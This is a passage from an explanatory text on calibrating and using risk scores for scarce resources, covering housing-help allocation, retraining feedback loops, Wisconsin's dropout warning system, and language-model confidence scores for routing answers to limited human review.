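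Sharma and Wilder calculated how much more weight someone at the 75th percentile of risk would need than someone at the 25th to justify choosing by risk in the five trials. When the model had access to outcomes in advance, and after they removed 5% of the data, even ratios approaching 100 to 1 were not enough in any trial. With realistic predictions and the same amount of data removed, choosing by risk did at least as well as choosing by benefit in two of the trials without any extra weight. The case for choosing by benefit therefore depends heavily on how well a programme can predict benefit.

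Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that these weights won't satisfy people who think need creates a claim to help regardless of the result. But that view is hard to defend when help achieves almost nothing. A place that leaves Carla with a 58% risk does not meet her need, and the county should look for a service that would. If it still serves her first, it should defend that choice on moral grounds, without assuming that the choice also prevents the most losses.

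### How allocation changes the records

When help works, people who receive it have the outcome less often than their scores predict. In the earlier recalibration example, this put class A level with class B, and more effective help can put class A below class B.

Suppose a place cuts a tenant's risk by three-quarters. In the first year, the programme gives all 100 places to class A and prevents 30 of its 40 expected losses. The county then retrains the model on that year's records without accounting for who received help.

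| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate without help | 40% | 20% | 5% | 115 |
| Places in year 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | |
| Recorded rate in year 1 | 10% | 20% | 5% | 85 |
| Places in year 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 | |
| Recorded rate in year 2 | 40% | 12.5% | 5% | 100 |

The new model gives class A a score of 0.10, so in the second year all the places go to class B, where they prevent 15 losses instead of 30. If the county retrains again on the second year's records alone, class A has the highest score again. Class A would then alternate between getting every place and getting none, although its risk without help never changed.

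*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) borrows a phrase from earlier work to call such scores "victims of their own success". As one remedy, *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) suggests calculating no scores for a random group of people and retraining only on that group. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) explains that in medicine, patients in this hold-out group can still receive all the same treatments, but their doctors don't see a risk score. The new model therefore predicts what happens under ordinary care. Los Angeles's lottery, by contrast, shows what happens to people who don't get a place.

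The county has to create the hold-out group deliberately. It can't use people who had a score but no place, because everyone in class A got a place in the first year. In other programmes, high scorers without a place may differ from other high scorers, for example because they refused help or a caseworker thought they would manage.

A larger hold-out group gives better estimates but leaves more people without the benefit of the scores. If the county withheld places from 10 random members of class A and gave those places to class B, it would prevent 28.5 losses instead of 30. But with only 10 people, the margin of error for class A's rate would be about 30 percentage points. Withholding 50 places would reduce the margin to about 14 points, but the programme would prevent only 22.5 losses.

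### When good calibration is bad news

If places had no effect, 40% of class A would still lose their homes, and the score of 0.40 would look perfectly calibrated. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for a model that divides patients into two types, in a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. A model that was calibrated before doctors used it to choose whom to treat stays calibrated afterwards only if, for each type, the treatment decision stayed the same or the treatment made no difference.

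A score can also stay calibrated because two changes cancel out. Rents might rise just enough to offset the programme's benefit, or help might benefit some people with a given score and harm others.

Measures of ranking ability can be equally misleading. In the first year of the tenant example, the AUC falls from 0.74 to 0.64 because the programme prevents losses among the highest scorers. An official who monitored only the AUC might withdraw a score that had helped prevent 30 losses.

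The opposite can happen when a programme serves people with the best prospects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they no longer get the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it. They then die sooner, as the model predicted, which raises its AUC.

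To tell these cases apart, officials need to know the outcomes for similar people with and without help. Suppose everyone in class A has a score of 0.40 and the county chooses at random which of them get places.

| Rate with a place | Rate without a place | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | The score is right and help works |
| 10% | 10% | The score is too high and help does nothing |
| 40% | 40% | The score is right and help does nothing |
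| 40% | 60% | Help works, but the score is now too low |

For everyone with a score, the records should show whether they were offered a place, whether they took it up, what help they received and what happened to them. If officials have outcomes only for people who received places, they can't distinguish the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth.

Assigning places by lottery tests whether the help works. To test whether scores improve decisions, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to only some doctors or other care staff, chosen at random. Comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction is less reliable, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

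### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. It gave each student a score from 0 to 100, the estimated chance of graduating from high school on time, so a low score meant high risk. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test results among the inputs. The system classified students as high-risk if their score plus a margin of error was below 78.5.

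The department called the score a "starting point for inquiry" and encouraged schools to combine it with more recent local information. School counsellors used it mainly to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The system also rated attendance, behaviour, mobility and test results separately. The department suggested that a school could then try to improve the attendance of a high-risk student who missed many classes.

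These separate ratings matter because knowing that a student will probably leave does not tell a school how to help. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) proves in a simple model that predicting the outcome is never the best guide to action unless there is a single decisive action. Suppose a college has 1,600 students. A quarter work too many hours, a quarter lack the necessary maths, and the two problems are independent. Students return for a second year only if they have neither problem.

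In that case, 700 will leave: 300 because of work alone, 300 because of maths alone and 100 because of both. A college that knew exactly who would leave, but not why, could tutor all 700 and keep 300 of them. One that knew only who was overworked could give financial aid to those 400 students and also keep 300.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the Wisconsin system with data on about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. The scores were too pessimistic, but they ranked students in roughly the right order, with an AUC of 0.80.

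But the scores were wrong by different amounts for different groups. Among students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White students scored around 35 and non-White students closer to 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have put White students ahead of non-White classmates who were equally at risk.

Successful help would also make students graduate more often than their scores predicted. But the estimated effect of a high-risk label was only about 5 points, so help could hardly explain a 45-point gap.

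That estimate comes from comparing students just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. These students were very similar, but only those below the line had the high-risk label, which marked them as a priority for schools. Among 1,888 students close to the line, the label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. For the line between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. The system may therefore have helped, but the results are also consistent with no effect. The comparison also cannot show whether students far below the line would have gained more or less.

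About two-thirds of districts logged in regularly, and the estimates cover only districts that logged in at least once a year, so the uncertainty is not due to schools ignoring the system altogether. But the label did not come with a particular service, and a high-risk student could receive tutoring, counselling or nothing, depending on the school.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could target help just as well using only information about schools and districts. Of the 11% of students rated at highest risk by a model that also used individual records, 61% graduated on time. The figure was 68% for a model that used only school and district information. If help adds 5 percentage points to the chances of anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate, helping either group would produce the same number of extra graduates.

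This conclusion assumes that both groups benefit equally, which the study did not establish. If the benefit rose in proportion to the risk of not graduating on time, the list based on individual records would add about a fifth more graduates than the school-based list would. A school-based list would also miss struggling students in successful schools, but it would suit help that goes to whole schools, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

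The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, saying it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of schools and students. Perdomo and colleagues had concluded that the main difficulty was finding help that works, since the students who needed it were easy to identify. They cite a trial in 73 Midwestern schools in which early-warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades. An advising programme that used student data did better in a six-year trial at Georgia State University, where Liu, Raji and colleagues report that graduation rates rose by 7 percentage points.

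## Language-model scores and limited human review

A company that uses a language model to answer 10,000 customer questions can't ask people to check every answer. Its scarce resource is the reviewers' time, and it wants to predict whether each answer is wrong. The risk score is therefore 1 minus the model's confidence that the answer is right. Reviewers can start with the highest scores and work down, as a housing programme does with tenants. But the company first has to get a probability from a system that produces text.

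### Four sources of a probability

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probabilities of the tokens in the answer can serve as one source of confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes the geometric mean of these probabilities, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its confidence is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3) = 0.71 and its risk score is 0.29. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) also tests a variant that asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True".

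A simpler method is to ask the model for a number, which also works with commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of settling each open geometry conjecture on a list, then had it attempt them.

The company could also ask the same question many times and use the share of replies that match the most common answer as the score. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 replies per question from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models.

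Some models released in 2026 return a probability instead of text, for example the probability that a message is harmful. Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested several of them, including Jev, in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*.

| Source of the probability | Model and task | ECE | AUC | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, read after the bare question | Five small open models, general questions | 0.31 | 0.57 | Kim and Kang |
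| Tokens, read after the original prompt | Same answers | 0.31 | 0.76 | Kim and Kang |
| Stated number | Same answers | 0.43 | 0.70 | Kim and Kang |
| "True" token | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, school science | 0.32 | – | *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* |
| Stated number | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, 87 open conjectures | 0.51 | 0.71 | Khaitan and colleagues |
| Agreement among 50 replies | GPT-4.1, graduate-level science | 0.41 | – | Ding |
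| Direct probability | Jev, harmful prompts | 0.03 | 0.96 | Messoudi and Mansar |
| Direct probability | Jev, relevant documents | 0.29 | 0.92 | Messoudi and Mansar |

Most of these errors are much larger than those in the tenant examples, where even doubling every score gave an ECE of 0.115. But the tasks and models differ too much to rank the methods from the table. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the sources are not interchangeable, because a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated probabilities are not, or the reverse.

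*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that studies from 2023 found that training on human feedback could make token probabilities less reliable, and that stated numbers were sometimes better. Kim and Kang show that such comparisons can depend on the text before the answer. They kept each answer fixed and changed only that text. The average token score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Token scores ranked answers worse than the stated numbers did in the first case, but better in the second. Three of their five models date from 2024 or earlier, but the shift also appeared in the newer ones.

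### Good on one task, bad on another

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chance of solving each of the 87 conjectures at 62% on average, but it solved only nine (10%). Its estimates implied about 54 solutions. Its ranking was still useful, since the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more included four of the nine it solved, compared with an average of 1.8 for 17 chosen at random. With so few solutions, the size of this advantage is uncertain. The model had also chosen the problems itself, keeping only those it rated at 50% or more.

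Stated numbers can be much better than this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 leading models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

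The same two models did badly on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of very difficult questions. Scale AI calculates calibration error on it as the root-mean-square gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. In February 2026 the error was 46 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, which got 34% of the questions right, and 50 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which got 46% right. Errors in the answer key may account for some of this, since a 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the benchmark's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. But errors in one part of the key can't explain most of a gap that large. A company therefore has to measure calibration on its own questions.

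It should also measure each type of question separately. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about physical reasoning and about recalling exact words from books, but slightly underconfident about questions that nobody could answer without having been there.

### When repeated answers agree

A language model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, so agreement among its replies doesn't show that they are accurate. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's replies to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement was that high on 77% of the questions, so a company that reviewed only the rest would have missed most of the errors.

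*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) gives one reason why agreement between a model's replies can mislead. It compares direct answers with answers given after written reasoning, using models that can do both. In all ten comparisons, two wrong replies to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller of two Qwen3 models on the same science benchmark that Ding used, the chance rose from 65% to 77%. Reasoning also lowered the average share of questions on which fewer than half of the replies were right, from 37% to 14%. Reviewers would have fewer errors to find, but disagreement between replies would be less useful for finding them.

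Combining a model's stated confidence with the agreement among its replies can rank its answers better than either measure alone. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. Their combined score averages the share of replies that give the majority answer and the mean confidence stated in those replies. If two replies agree and state 90% and 80%, the score is (1 + 0.85)/2 = 0.925. In mathematics, this score had an AUC of 0.84 with only two replies. With eight replies, stated confidence alone had an AUC of 0.81 and agreement alone had 0.79. The combined score also did best in science and the humanities. Del and colleagues measured only ranking, not calibration.

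Extra training can improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one such method, CalibSFT. When the confidence score was the average confidence stated in the replies that agreed, CalibSFT cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.18 to 0.10 on benchmarks like those used in training. On other benchmarks, it cut the ECE from 0.31 to 0.18, which is still poor.

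### Ten thousand answers and 500 reviews

Suppose the company's customers ask about policies and calculations, and its reviewers have time to check 500 answers. The faulty scores in the table match the true error rate for policy questions but are only a quarter of it for calculations.

| Question | Answers | True error rate | Calibrated score | Faulty score | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
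| Hard calculation | 500 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 200 |
| Hard policy | 500 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 100 |
| Easy calculation | 1,500 | 4% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 60 |
| Easy policy | 7,500 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 150 |
| All | 10,000 | 5.1% | | | 510 |

The reviewers check the hard calculations when the scores are calibrated, but the hard policy questions when they use the faulty scores. We assume that they correct every error they see.

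| How the company chooses 500 answers | Errors caught | Errors that escape | Escapes predicted by the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scores | 200 | 310 | 310 |
| Faulty scores | 100 | 410 | 215 |
| Calibrated scores, all halved | 200 | 310 | 155 |
| At random | 25.5 | 484.5 | – |

With the faulty scores, 100 more errors reach customers, and the company expects only about half as many errors as actually reach them. As in the tenant example, halving every score makes only the forecast worse, but it produces a larger ECE (0.0255) than the faulty scores do (0.0195). Both values would be excellent compared with most results for language models.

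The company could find the fault by moving 50 reviews from policy answers to the calculation answers with the highest scores. The scores imply 5 errors among those calculation answers, but the reviewers would find about 20. The move would also increase the total number of errors caught, because the 50 policy answers would have contained only 10.

### The error rate among unreviewed answers

Messoudi and Mansar prove an identity that explains the gap between 215 and 410. Let y be 1 if an answer is wrong, p its risk score, c(p) the observed error rate at that score and τ the cut-off, so that nobody reviews answers with p below τ. The error rate among unreviewed answers is

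E[y | p < τ] = E[c(p) | p < τ] = E[p | p < τ] + E[c(p) − p | p < τ].

The first step averages within each score, as in the adding-up result, and the second adds and subtracts p. So the error rate equals the mean score of the unreviewed answers plus their mean calibration gap.

With the faulty scores and a cut-off of 0.20, the company leaves 9,500 answers unreviewed. Their scores add up to 215. The gaps add up to 500 × 0.30 = 150 for the hard calculations and 1,500 × 0.03 = 45 for the easy ones, so

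215/9,500 + 195/9,500 = 410/9,500, or about 4.3%.

The difference between the unreviewed answers' error rate and their mean score depends only on the calibration gaps below the cut-off, where positive and negative gaps can cancel out. If few answers are below the cut-off, this difference can be large even when the expected calibration error (ECE) is small. For example, if the ECE is 0.02 and only a tenth of answers go unreviewed, their error rate could be up to 20 percentage points above their mean score.

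If the scores are calibrated, the gap is zero and the error rate can't exceed τ, because every unreviewed answer scores less than τ. A company that wants an error rate of at most 5% could therefore set the cut-off at 0.05, but this can send far more answers to review than necessary. In the example, all 1,000 hard questions would go to review, leaving an error rate of 2.3%, while reviewing only 29 hard calculations would bring the expected rate down to 5%.

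With real scores too, the rule often exceeds its target error rate. Messoudi and Mansar tested it on six datasets, with targets from 5% to 50%. In their setup, nobody reviews the uncertain cases and the system instead blocks the message or keeps the document by default, but the arithmetic is the same. The error rate among the other cases exceeded the target in 42% of settings. In the worst setting, it was 73 percentage points above a target of 5%.

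### Setting the cut-off from labelled data

The company can control the error rate without calibrated scores by using a sample of answers that people have already marked right or wrong to choose the cut-off. Perez-Lebel and colleagues showed that this can replace recalibration, but a small sample needs a margin for chance.

Messoudi and Mansar tested choosing the cut-off that did best on the sample while keeping the sample error rate within the target. On new data, the error rate exceeded the target in 52% of settings. A cut-off that only just meets the target on one sample will often miss it on the next. The average excess was only 1.2 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for trusting the scores.

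A method called Learn Then Test adds the margin. The company lists possible cut-offs in advance and starts with the lowest, which leaves the fewest answers unreviewed. If N labelled answers are below it and K of them are wrong, the company calculates the probability of seeing K or fewer errors if the true error rate were equal to the target α:

Σ C(N, k) α^k (1 − α)^(N − k), summed from k = 0 to K.

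If this probability is at most δ, say 10%, the cut-off passes and the company tries the next one. It stops at the first failure and uses the highest cut-off that passed. The chance that the chosen cut-off's true error rate exceeds the target is then at most δ. With δ at 10%, a target of 5% and 200 labelled answers below the cut-off, 5 errors would pass and 6 would fail, even though 6 errors in 200 is only 3%.

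In the tests, this method exceeded the target in 7.8% of settings, but it often found no acceptable cut-off. With a target of 5%, it found one for only 10 of 47 combinations of model and dataset. Even with no errors, a target of 5% requires at least 45 labelled answers below the cut-off, and a target of 1% requires 230.

Good ranking helps more here than good calibration. On one document-search dataset, extra training worsened the calibration of Kev, a small open model, but improved its ranking. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.05 to 0.16, and its area under the ROC curve (AUC) rose from 0.60 to 0.81. With a target of 15%, only the retrained version had a cut-off that met the target, and that cut-off discarded half of the irrelevant documents.

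*LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less cautious rule. It picks the highest cut-off for which the number of errors among the accepted labelled answers, plus 1, is at most α times the number accepted. With 200 accepted answers and a target of 5%, it allows 9 errors instead of 5. But its guarantee holds only on average over possible labelled samples, so the cut-off from the company's own sample could give an error rate above the target. The rule can also pass an uncertain question to a second model before sending it to a person, which could save some human reviews.

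Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, start from the same constraint but claim only that their guarantee holds as the labelled sample grows. The standard proof for small samples doesn't apply because it requires the total to move in one direction as more answers are accepted, and each accepted answer can raise or lower the total depending on whether it is right. Learn Then Test is therefore safer for a company with only a few hundred labelled answers.

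All these guarantees assume the labelled answers are typical of future ones. *Learn Then Test* requires independent draws from the same population. *LEC* requires the slightly weaker condition of exchangeability, which means the order of the labelled and new answers carries no information. Both conditions can fail if customers start asking about a new product or if somebody tries to fool the model.

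The guarantees also cover only the overall error rate. With the faulty scores in the example, the unreviewed answers have an error rate of 4.3%, which meets a 5% target, even though they include 500 hard calculations, 40% of which are wrong. The company would need a separate target and labelled sample for calculations to prevent this.

A guaranteed error rate also doesn't determine the number of reviews. Lin and Dong set a target error rate of 15% for two small open models. The models could keep 46.2% of their answers on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, and 58.7% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. With 10,000 answers, that would leave about 5,400 on CoQA or 4,100 on MedMCQA for reviewers who have time for 500.

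A company that can review only 500 answers has to choose a cut-off score that fits that limit, then use labelled answers to test whether the unreviewed answers meet its target error rate. If they don't, it can pay for more reviews, withhold some answers or accept a higher error rate.

### How AI probabilities affect people's own judgement

Reviewers also have to judge how likely they are to be right, and seeing an AI system's probabilities can change those judgments. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested this on 300 novices, who estimated the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer.

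The participants first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI system's prediction after each. Finally, they judged 180 cells with no help. The AI system was 94% accurate in every case, but the experiment showed its predictions in three ways:

| What participants saw | Calibration error of the AI's probabilities | Participants' error before | Participants' error after |
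|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Recalibrated, more certain probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062 | Little change |
| "Blast" or "non-blast" only | – | 0.067 | Little change |

The errors are the calibration term of the Brier score. Only the badly calibrated display, which gave cautious estimates, improved people's own calibration. At the start, participants were right about 70% of the time, but almost half of their estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%. The cautious display gave them an example of less extreme estimates. The recalibrated display's very certain estimates were justified because the AI system was so accurate, but that level of certainty didn't suit participants, who were wrong far more often.

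Accuracy in telling the cells apart rose by 3 or 4 percentage points in all three groups, so participants who saw the cautious display did not become better at it than the others. Those participants seem to have become more cautious about every cell without learning which ones were hard. If reviewers changed in the same way, their estimates would better predict the number of errors but would rank cases for a second opinion in much the same order.

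The experiment tested novices on one task in a single session, and measured their judgement when they no longer had the AI system. It therefore doesn't show that reviewers make better decisions while looking at understated probabilities. The paper cites earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI adviser appeared more certain. It also argues that any display adjusted for teaching should be labelled as adjusted, and that the calibrated probability should remain available.
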